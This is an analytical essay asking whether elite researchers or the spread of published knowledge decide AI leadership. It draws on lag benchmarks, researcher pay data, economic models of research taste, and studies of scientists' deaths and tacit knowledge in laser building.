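# Do the best researchers decide who leads in AI, or can others catch up with published knowledge?

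## The two positions and what a frontier model takes to build

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A handful of companies, most of them American, build such models, and they compete for the few hundred top researchers who have produced original frontier results or led frontier training runs. Companies pay these people far more than other skilled staff because they believe the best people decide who leads. The opposing view is that techniques spread through papers, downloadable models and people who change jobs, so a team of strong engineers with no famous members can reproduce the leaders' results, even if every member trained in their home country.

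The two positions mostly describe different jobs, so they conflict less than they seem to. A team that is catching up already knows that the thing can be done, and often has a published account of how. A team trying to lead has neither, and must decide what to try. Vandenbussche, Aghion and Meghir (2006), in *Growth, distance to frontier and composition of human capital*, modelled a similar split between countries, which can improve their technology by inventing or by imitating. Assuming that inventing takes more skill, they concluded that skilled workers add more to growth the closer a country is to the technological frontier. They found support for this in data on 19 OECD countries from 1960 to 2000. But the evidence in this field is shaky, and Cerina and Manca, in *Catch me if you learn*, call the results of the many earlier panel studies weak and sometimes contradictory. A country is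 also a poor stand-in for an AI lab. Still, the model suggests that exceptional people should matter more to whoever is in front than to whoever is behind.

### Inputs and stages

Building a frontier model takes compute, data, methods and people. Compute is the computing power that a lab uses to train models, run experiments or serve users, and analysts measure training compute in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Data includes text, code and images, and a growing share of it is material that companies commission from people or generate with other models. Methods are the designs and procedures that turn compute and data into a working system.

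Better methods can replace a surprising amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's total. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, against 126 for GPT-4. Three years of improvements in methods and data probably account for most of that. People develop the methods and also decide how to use the other resources.

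The work has roughly three overlapping stages. In the experimental stage, a lab uses part of its compute (its experiment compute) to test new ideas. Researchers propose a change, train small models with and without it, and check whether the gain persists in larger models. No lab can try everything, so much depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running and at interpreting their results.

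Pretraining follows. It is one very long run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Much of the work falls to engineers, because a run this large breaks in ways that small experiments do not. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software stack as GPT-4, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT-4.5*). Researchers and infrastructure teams chose the model's shape and training settings together, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking training runs. A rare bug in a summing routine produced wrong results without any error message and took staff a long time to find. According to the same account, once the new system worked, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people.

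Post-training makes the raw text predictor useful. The team trains it further on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is trained to favour those that score well. The score may come from human preferences, another model or an automatic check that the answer is right. Researchers design the scoring and study what the model learns from it, while engineers build the systems that let the process run for longer. Latent Space's *State of Post-Training* (2025), a podcast episode with the OpenAI researcher Josh McGrath, attributes recent progress more to data quality and scores a lab can trust than to new optimisation methods.

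Besides the model, this work produces a recipe, which is the full set of choices behind the run, such as model size, data mix, order of steps and tricks. Part of a recipe is codified knowledge, which someone has written down in a paper, in code or in a released model. The rest is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold from practice and find hard to write down, such as how to recognise a run that is about to fail. Diffusion is the spread of models, code, data and methods from their first developer to others. Codified knowledge diffuses as fast as others can download it, but tacit knowledge spreads mostly when the people who hold it move elsewhere.

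In this debate, "second-tier talent" means skilled engineers and researchers who have no record of frontier work. The label describes reputation, and some of these people may be as able as the stars but have lacked the compute or the employer to show it.

### Reading a lag off benchmark dates

The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. Analysts measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. A few entries from Epoch AI's May 2026 data show how to read the lag from these scores.

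| Model | Company | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind (US) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI (US) | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Kimi K2.6 scored above GPT-5 eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out. But the frontier did not pass 151.60 until Gemini 3 Pro in November, so on its release Kimi K2.6 was where the leaders had been five months earlier. Both are valid measures of the lag. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a model, then drops, so a careful average has to cover the time between releases as well as the release dates. The difference in scores gives another estimate. Kimi K2.6 was six points below GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier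 has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, six points is also about five months.

The measured lag also depends on whether a statistical tie counts as catching up. GLM-5.1 scored six hundredths of a point below GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so it had caught up only if ties count. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) with the history of the frontier. The average lag was four months with ties allowed and six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

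Epoch AI used a similar method to compare the United States and China on data from 2023 to December 2025, and found a gap that averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The true gaps may be somewhat larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests, and the leading labs do not always release their strongest models.

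### The case for talent density

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is most closely associated with the phrase "talent density beats talent mass". In November 2024 the interviewer Lex Fridman attributed the phrase to him, and Amodei replied that it seemed truer to him every month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He then asked which of two companies you would rather have. One has 100 people, all extremely able and committed to its mission. The other has 1,000, of whom 200 are just as able and committed and 800 are random employees of big technology firms.

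Amodei prefers the company of 100, although the larger one has twice as many brilliant people, because he thinks the other 800 employees would make those 200 less effective. In his view, people trust each other and work harder when they see that all their colleagues are able and dedicated. Otherwise, the company adds processes and guardrails, and managers spend their time on political disputes. Amodei thought a shared purpose could make up for almost every other disadvantage. He said Anthropic had slowed its hiring for these reasons, after growing from 300 to 800 people in the first seven or eight months of that year. He was describing his own company's recruiting policy, so some salesmanship is likely, and his thought experiment is not evidence.

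Two other remarks in the same interview bear more directly on who can catch up, and they point to different answers. In the first, Amodei says he was no better a programmer than the hundreds of people he worked with, and that a hundred of his staff are better at tasks like writing the low-level code that runs on the chips. His advantage, he says, was being willing to ask what would happen if a network with 30 million parameters had 50 million instead, and to plot the graph. He says fewer than ten people moved the whole field forward by taking that question seriously, but that anyone could have done the work if somebody had told them it was important. If he is right, a tiny number of people decided who went first, and their advantage began to shrink as soon as others heard the answer.

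Amodei's remark on post-training points the other way. He says that when Anthropic has an edge there, it usually comes from better infrastructure, cleaner data, or skill at combining known techniques, rather than from a secret method. He sums this up as "practice and trade craft" and compares it to designing aircraft. This is tacit knowledge, which a rival cannot get from a paper. It also seems to belong to a team more than to any one star, which fits the idea of talent density much better than the idea of paying a fortune for one person.

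### What Kai-Fu Lee claimed in 2018

Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* is a well-known early statement of the opposing view. Lee earned a doctorate in AI at Carnegie Mellon, ran Google's business in China and then became a venture capitalist there. He argues in the book that AI had passed from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis—and Proposes a Solution*, Lee said that the person who made a discovery had a huge edge in the age of discovery, whereas in the age of implementation many practitioners know the algorithms and success depends on speed, execution, capital and data. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summarized this by saying that engineers "need only be competent, not geniuses".

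That version leaves out the conditions. Lee was talking about applications. "For most applications, you don't really need super AI experts," he said in a talk that Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* reports. The discovery he meant was deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, and implementation meant applying it field by field, to loan approvals, face recognition or self-driving cars. *The Four Waves of A.I* (Lee, 2018), an essay adapted from the book, describes the AI of the day as narrow, with each system confined to a single domain. Lee wrote that general AI would need dozens of big breakthroughs, and that the field had seen one in 60 years.

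The argument also rested on data. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public interview soon after the book came out, Lee said that the best way to improve an AI product was to get more data, if possible, rather than hire three brilliant scientists. He estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as an American equivalent and three to four times as much information on each, or roughly ten times the data. That reasoning suits a system that learns from clicks and payments. It applies poorly to a model that learns from the world's writing, because records of restaurant orders are probably little help to it.

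Lee estimated that the world had perhaps 1,000 "super experts", with ten in the United States for every one in China. China had more of the roughly 100,000 regular experts than the United States, and many more of the million "mini-experts". It therefore had the engineers "to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI". His argument assumed that no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning was coming. He acknowledged that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead such a breakthrough if it came.

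One did come, with general language models, and Lee's conditional forecast held up better than his main claim. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 through 2025 came from the United States. The gap may have narrowed since then. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reported that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 ranked third on a rival index at its release, behind two American models.

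In WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), Lee said that American scientists publish their papers for the whole world to build on. Today's defenders of the catch-up view keep this part of his thesis and his point about the large supply of ordinary experts, but they no longer limit the argument to applications. Lee's book does not support this bolder claim. Lee himself later dropped the limit and founded 01.AI, which trained its own general models.

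### Three questions that get confused

People who argue about talent tend to conflate three questions: whether followers can reproduce a result, how quickly they can do so, and whether they can produce the next result first.

One successful reproduction shows that a result is reproducible, and both sides could accept many such reproductions. Amodei practically concedes this when he says that anyone could have run the scaling experiments once they knew to.

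The time followers take to catch up is evidence of whether the knowledge needed to build a frontier model is mostly codified or mostly tacit. If it is mostly written down, the lag should be short and depend on money and chips. If it is mostly learned through practice, followers should need longer, or need to hire someone who has done the work before. A short lag can mislead if the follower used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower's speed then depends partly on having the leader's product to learn from, and it could not keep that pace if it were in the lead.

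Even a short lag doesn't show that followers can take the lead. A company that stayed exactly four months behind for ten years would have shown that techniques spread quickly, but it would never have led. Nor does staying in front year after year show that a company's researchers are responsible, because the companies that do so also have more compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times its figure for Kimi K2.5. Separating the effects of researchers and compute requires cases where one changed and the other did not, such as researchers who moved to a company with plenty of chips, or teams without stars that matched a leader on a fraction of the compute.

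## Why a few researchers are paid far more than the rest

The very high salaries of a few researchers are the clearest sign that companies believe in exceptional people. But a lab that pays one researcher as much as thirty others may not expect that person to do the work of thirty, because several things besides skill can raise a researcher's pay.

### What researchers earn

Labs rarely publish what they pay individuals, so most figures are estimates or leaks. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly compares pay at three levels, taking postdoc pay from US survey data, ordinary lab pay from the salary site Levels.fyi and star pay from news reports.

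Company-wide averages are more reliable. Anthropic had to disclose its costs in a prospectus when it applied for a stock-market listing in 2026, and TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) divides its personnel costs by the number of staff. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) takes the chief executive's pay from the same prospectus. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so the figure for its staff comes second-hand from Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis of its financial records. For China, Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article from the technology outlet 36Kr, relies on researchers, recruiters and headhunters, many of them unnamed.

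In the table, "confirmed" means that the number comes from a company's own filing. Dollar values for China assume seven yuan to the dollar.

| Who | Pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | about $50,000 a year | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Ordinary researcher at a frontier lab | about $1 million a year | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Star researcher at a frontier lab | over $30 million a year | Estimate from news reports, Epoch AI |
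| Average OpenAI employee, 2025 | $1.5 million, stock only | Reported, Wilkins |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | $322,000 for the quarter | Confirmed total, TechRadar's division |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | about $18 million | Confirmed, Mint |
| Chinese doctoral intern in a core AI team | 5,000–6,000 yuan a day (about $700–$860) | Reported, Wallstreetcn |
| Ordinary Chinese AI researcher | 2–3 million yuan a year (about $290,000–$430,000) | Reported, Wallstreetcn |
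| Chinese star | over 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) | Reported, Wallstreetcn |

On these figures, a star researcher earns about 30 times as much as an ordinary colleague and 600 times as much as a postdoc. Pay in China is lower, but the gaps are proportionally just as large. Only a few people in each company's model team earn more than 100 million yuan, and perhaps 10 to 20 at each large company earn more than 10 million.

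Pay at the top has risen quickly. In early 2025, Brookings' *Researchers United?* put the pay packages of standout researchers at $5 million or more a year. Epoch AI's figure for May 2026 was about six times that. In China, a doctoral intern now earns in two days what an average one earned in a month two years ago.

Anthropic's confirmed figure of $322,000 covers every kind of employee and includes payroll taxes and benefits, and nearly two-thirds of it is stock. It leaves out restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that depended on the listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recorded no cost for these units and expected to book $23.7 billion for them in later years.

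Employees paid in stock also gain from joining early. Anthropic employees could buy shares at an average of 52 cents with options granted through 2023, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the company sold its shares to the public at $83. In the same article, Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private shares, says early junior hires should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. Administrative staff received stock too. An AI employee's wealth is therefore a poor guide to ability, and even an annual package can be misleading if most of it is stock whose price later rose many times over.

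### Why one researcher might be worth so much

The argument for paying stars this much starts with a shortage of computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which would multiply the company's labour by 900. The researchers guessed that progress would speed up by only 2 to 20 times, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said a backlog of runs was already waiting for compute.

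These estimates come from only five people, all contacts of the interviewers, who were guessing about a hypothetical. Still, the estimate that 900 times as much labour would increase speed at most 20-fold suggests that a lab can't easily make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them.

If the number of experiments is more or less fixed, a lab can learn faster only by getting more from each one, which depends on research taste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated coding to matter less and less as experiment compute runs short. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the remaining gains come mainly from taste. Epoch AI mentions an extreme case, the "yolo run", in which a researcher changes many things in a training run at once, trusting intuition that they will work together. Most people would have to test the changes one at a time, and each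 test uses compute.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much better research taste can get. One thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others, so choosing well could bring very large gains. Another thought that many researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it.

The value of a researcher's judgement also depends on the subject. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) describes innovation as a search across a landscape. If the landscape is random, nobody can predict where the best results are, and only more testing helps. If it has hidden structure, good judgement can save a great deal of testing. Cunningham was asking how much AI could speed up innovation, but the same reasoning applies to human judgement. AI research seems to have at least some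 structure, since the gains from larger networks were regular enough for Amodei and a few others to bet on them early.

Finally, a better training method improves a model for all its users at once, whereas a plumber fixes one sink at a time. ChatGPT alone has almost a billion users, so a lab can spread the cost of one very expensive researcher over an enormous market.

### Ten experiments and a formula

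Epoch AI illustrates the argument with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them. "Merely very good" researchers all get insights from the same two, so hiring more than one of them adds nothing, and the lab can get the third insight only by hiring the star.

This result depends on the very good researchers all learning from the same two experiments. Suppose instead that each learns from two of the ten at random, independently of the others. Two of them would then learn from 3.6 different experiments on average, more than the star, and three would learn from 4.9. So the example supports high pay only if very good researchers tend to miss the same things, which is plausible for a group with similar training and less so for a varied one.

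A single formula covers both versions:

ideas found = D(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers, D is the number of ideas that people of their quality can find, and k is the speed at which each person finds them. The formula follows from assuming that each extra researcher finds new ideas in proportion to how many findable ideas remain. The share still unfound is e^(−kn), which shrinks with each hire but never reaches zero. Hiring more people of the same quality brings the lab closer to finding all D ideas, but only better people raise D. In Epoch AI's version of the example, D is two for very good researchers and three for the star, and one person is enough to find all the ideas within reach. In the random version, D is ten for everyone and each researcher finds a fifth of the ideas the others have missed.

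The idea comes from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* by Cunningham and Shetty (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They built it to compare AI agents with human researchers. In the model, research ideas are apples on a tree. Humans can reach every apple, while an AI agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the upper branches. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, then on its own it picks a share λ(1 − e^(−rx)) of all the apples, where x is spending on the robot and r is the rate at which it finds apples. Epoch AI suggested applying the same reasoning to researchers of different quality.

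The formula can turn a small edge into a large difference in value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose D is 100 ideas for ordinary researchers and k is 0.1, so that 30 of them find 95 ideas. A 31st ordinary researcher adds about half an idea. If the lab instead hires a star who works at the same speed but can reach 110 ideas, the star adds about 1.4, three times as much, because nobody else is competing for the last ten. In a lab of 50, another ordinary researcher adds only 0.06 of an idea and the star adds about one, which is 16 times as much. The star's reach is 10% greater in both cases, but the ratio between the star's contribution and the next ordinary hire's grows with the size of the lab.

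The gap grows again if the star can direct other people to the harder ideas. If all 31 researchers in the smaller lab could reach 110 ideas with the star's guidance, the lab would find about ten more ideas than before.

The model leaves out some important things. Cunningham and Shetty point out that real researchers can direct their search instead of picking at random, and that progress depends on scarce compute as well as on thinking. Epoch AI adds that researchers can coordinate and differ from one another, so a new hire may reach ideas that equally good colleagues can't. Coordination and variety make ordinary researchers more useful than the formula implies, but scarce compute reduces what each extra one contributes.

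Cunningham and Shetty's best evidence on high and low apples is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One deep contribution was Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which cut the time by 21%. Two records that mostly brought in techniques already known elsewhere cut it by more, 32% and 30%. Muon later spread too, and Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. In this contest, at least, borrowing techniques worked as well as inventing them while there were still known techniques to borrow.

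### What a 1% gain is worth

Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate of what a researcher's taste is worth in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or $11.9 billion at a yearly rate. A researcher whose choices let the company learn the same amount from 1% less compute would save it about $119 million a year. Saving about a quarter of 1% would be enough to cover a $30 million salary.

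The $11.9 billion includes final training runs and Anthropic's own use of its models, so spending on compute for experiments is smaller by an unknown amount. If it were half the total, 1% would be worth $59 million and the star would need to save half of 1%, which is still a tiny improvement. The compute may also be worth more to Anthropic than it cost, since the company says customer demand exceeds the compute it has.

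Wallstreetcn reports the same reasoning in China. A complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or more than 100 million, so pursuing one wrong direction can waste more money than several researchers' salaries.

This arithmetic also helps explain why star pay rose so fast. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on the same kinds of compute, so a 1% saving was worth about $24 million a year. Twelve months later the same saving was worth five times as much, though it may have taken no more skill to achieve. Loose estimates from Brookings and Epoch AI suggest that star pay rose about sixfold over roughly the same period. The match is too rough to prove that pay follows the size of the budget a researcher can influence, but it is consistent with that idea.

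A small lab can't justify the same salary. At a company that spends $100 million a year on research compute, a 1% gain in efficiency is worth $1 million. The biggest spenders can therefore outbid everyone else for the same person, and the best researchers will tend to gather at the companies that already have the most compute.

Even at Anthropic, salaries are still a smaller cost than compute. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion. TechRadar puts the cost of all personnel over the same months at $4.8 billion.

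### What else can raise pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in ability can bring a large difference in pay, which he called the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work reach a big market and that quantity be a poor substitute for quality, as in sprinting, where two slightly slower runners can't replace a faster one. Epoch AI gives the example of Usain Bolt, who won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and received nearly all the attention.

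US pay data fit Rosen's first condition. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Epoch AI. For truck drivers, who serve one client at a time, the ratio is 1.4.

AI research clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether ordinary researchers learn from the same two experiments. Epoch AI thinks it meets the second condition because labs are short of compute, and concludes that someone only twice as good as the median could earn far more than twice as much. If so, a hundredfold gap in pay would be weak evidence of the size of the gap in skill.

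However, Epoch AI also mentions an argument that large differences in pay could partly reflect large differences in output. Good research may need several skills that multiply each other, such as inventing algorithms, writing fast code and coordinating large clusters of chips. If so, someone moderately better at each would be much better overall.

Competition between labs pushes pay up further. Suppose that being first with a more capable model is worth $20 billion in extra profit. A researcher who raises a lab's chance of being first by half a percentage point is then worth $100 million to it, even if a rival would have made the same discovery a few months later. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster with almost no benefit to society. It gives the same explanation for the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to OpenAI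 staff. Such offers can be rational for the company, but they reflect the value of being early, which may last only until rivals catch up.

Companies also pay for what a researcher knows about a rival's work. Senior researchers know the results of expensive experiments, including the failures, which almost nobody publishes. Wallstreetcn reports that Chinese companies hire people for their recipes, and compares them to chefs whose dishes spread through the city when they change restaurants. It also reports that some candidates give away their team's methods in the job interview. The price of a secret reflects how much it would cost to rediscover, even though the person who holds it may have been one of dozens who worked on it. This hiring is evidence that knowledge spreads between companies, since they are paying to speed that up.

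A company may also try to hire researchers to weaken a rival. An employee of one large Chinese company told 36Kr that it had identified a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire them all. If any refused, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors. So a researcher might be worth paying even if their new employer had little work for them. According to a ByteDance employee, the company keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. ByteDance presumably pays these researchers very well, even though it could continue its research if it lost one of the teams.

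Finally, many stars are managers. Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, recently described himself as one. Part of a manager's value lies in the team's work, and Epoch AI expects this part to grow as researchers spend more time directing AI agents. Epoch AI also acknowledges that labs could be wrong about how much researcher quality matters. Labs have few ways to check, because research taste is hard to recognise before someone has had a chance to use it, and a famous paper is much easier to see.

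### How big the gap in taste may be

The AI Futures Project assumes that the best researcher in a thousand, ranked by taste, gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Its model gives taste a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, here about 1.5. A researcher at the 90th percentile would get about 1.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median.

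The figure of 3.7 is more a judgement than a measurement. The project states that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It surveyed 12 people about taste but warns against relying on the results. The results it reports mostly concern the shape of the distribution. Respondents thought that taste rises with each standard deviation about as fast between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. That supports using a constant factor per standard deviation, but it doesn't establish whether 3.7 is the right value.

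If that estimate is roughly right, researchers differ much less in taste than in pay, which is about thirty times higher for a star than for an ordinary researcher at the same lab. The two comparisons may not use the same median, but the difference is too large to be due to that alone. Rosen's effect, racing and secrets would have to explain the rest of the pay gap.

Even so, 3.7 times is a lot. The project also guesses that experiments have diminishing returns, so that doubling the compute gives much less than double the results. By its estimates, a lab full of median researchers would need more than seven times the experiment compute to match a lab full of people at the 3.7 level. No real lab is made up entirely of such people. The model averages taste across all of a company's researchers, which probably undervalues the few who choose directions for everyone else. The project planned to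 replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

Measuring research taste directly would be more informative than any survey, but researchers have only begun to try, mostly with AI models. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify a researcher's quality. Existing tests, such as METR's RE-Bench, use small, isolated tasks, whereas work at a lab involves millions of lines of code, vague goals and many colleagues.

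### How many people can lead a training run

Pay also depends on how many people can do the job. If thousands of people were as good as the top researchers, hiring one more would add little, and labs would have no reason to bid so high.

Estimates of how many such researchers exist are anecdotal. In a Brookings article, a venture capitalist recalls hearing from an "accomplished AI technologist" that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. The venture capitalist adds that the number had grown by early 2025, though very few people could extend the frontier. In China, a headhunter called York told 36Kr that about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pretraining. A ByteDance recruiter recalled that the company's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names.

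The estimates of 100 people worldwide and 200 in China alone can both be right only if they count different things. Leading a large pretraining run is probably easier than making a model that equals the best in the world, and the Chinese estimate is more recent. Headhunters also have a reason to make their candidates sound rare.

According to the 36Kr article, employers want people with experience of training on ten thousand chips, but only a few companies have that many, and very few people at those companies get to lead a run. The number of proven leaders therefore depends on how many of these runs there have been and who was chosen to lead them, and has little to do with talent. That number should grow as more companies can afford runs of that size.

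## What other fields show about stars and unwritten skill

An AI lab can't easily check whether a star was worth the money, because it never sees the same training run with somebody else in charge. People who study other fields have found ways around this. Some economists look for events that removed a scientist for reasons unrelated to the work, such as a sudden death or a political purge, and measure what happened to those left behind. The sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a device and recorded what the published instructions left out.

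### When a star disappears

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. They matched nearly all of the 5,267 medical-school academics who had written papers with one of these stars to a similar scientist whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. After the death, a coauthor's yearly output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. Part of that drop was the loss of joint papers with the star, but output written without the star also fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors did not recover.

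The loss of a teammate can't explain the whole effect, because the average pair had last published together nine years earlier. The stars' influence over funding doesn't seem to explain it either. Coauthors of stars with ties to the grant panels of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, lost no more than other stars' coauthors. Coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost the most. Azoulay and colleagues put the drop at about 12% for the quarter with the greatest overlap. Coauthors of the most cited stars also lost more, though that difference is only borderline statistically significant. Most likely, the coauthors lost a source of ideas, although some stars may also have been recommending their coauthors' work to journal editors.

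By a rough estimate, each star accounted for about as many papers as four coauthors. The average star had 47 coauthors, and 5% of their combined output is about what two and a half of them would produce. The star's own papers add about 1.6 coauthors' worth, though the coauthors were eight years younger on average. The estimate leaves out the importance of particular discoveries, and the coauthors were accomplished themselves, with more than a quarter from the same elite pool as the stars. Still, four is far below the thirtyfold gap in pay at AI labs.

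Losing a star did much less harm to the field as a whole. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 stars who died while still active and 3,076 narrow subfields around their recent work, identified by an algorithm that groups papers by topic. Compared with similar subfields whose stars had lived, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, the rise had fully made up for the decline. The extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and they mostly didn't build on the star's work. Most were by scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

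The stars seem to have been keeping good people out, probably without trying to. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. The newcomers arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Graff Zivin says in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field* that this does not make stars bad for science.

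For a whole field, the result supports the view that others can do the work, since they did it once the star had gone. It does not show that a laboratory can replace a star it loses, because the newcomers had never worked with that person and presumably had jobs elsewhere.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the value of scientists with the value of facilities at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Each shock hit some departments much harder than others, which made the comparison possible. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would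 move it to the 48th.

Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. Waldinger told Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run". Losing stars did far more damage than losing other scientists, and Waldinger thinks this is because stars attract other good scientists. If so, a department that lost its stars also lost the people who would have joined them.

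### What written instructions leave out

These studies measure how much people matter without showing what they know that others don't. Collins (1974) looked for that knowledge in *The TEA Set*, which follows attempts to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

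Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. They usually learned through visits and phone calls, but four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved somebody moving for a longer period. Twice, researchers tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

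Some of this was secrecy between competitors. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that you have done something, and never enough for anyone else to do it. But often the builders didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or the laser would not work. Visitors to a working laser saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they copied it. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made their wire too long.

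Builders could also go wrong by taking a detail too seriously. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them found the job impossible. Meanwhile, another British team built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American team built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that talk between the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

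Collins acknowledges that this was an unusually good case for his argument, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the equipment. His footnotes suggest that the barrier was lower than the main story implies. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. An American university was able to start building from a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, though it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances.

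A lack of tacit knowledge can hold people up for much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Russian scientists made the measurement about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it, in 1999. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay.

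### How long the advantage lasts

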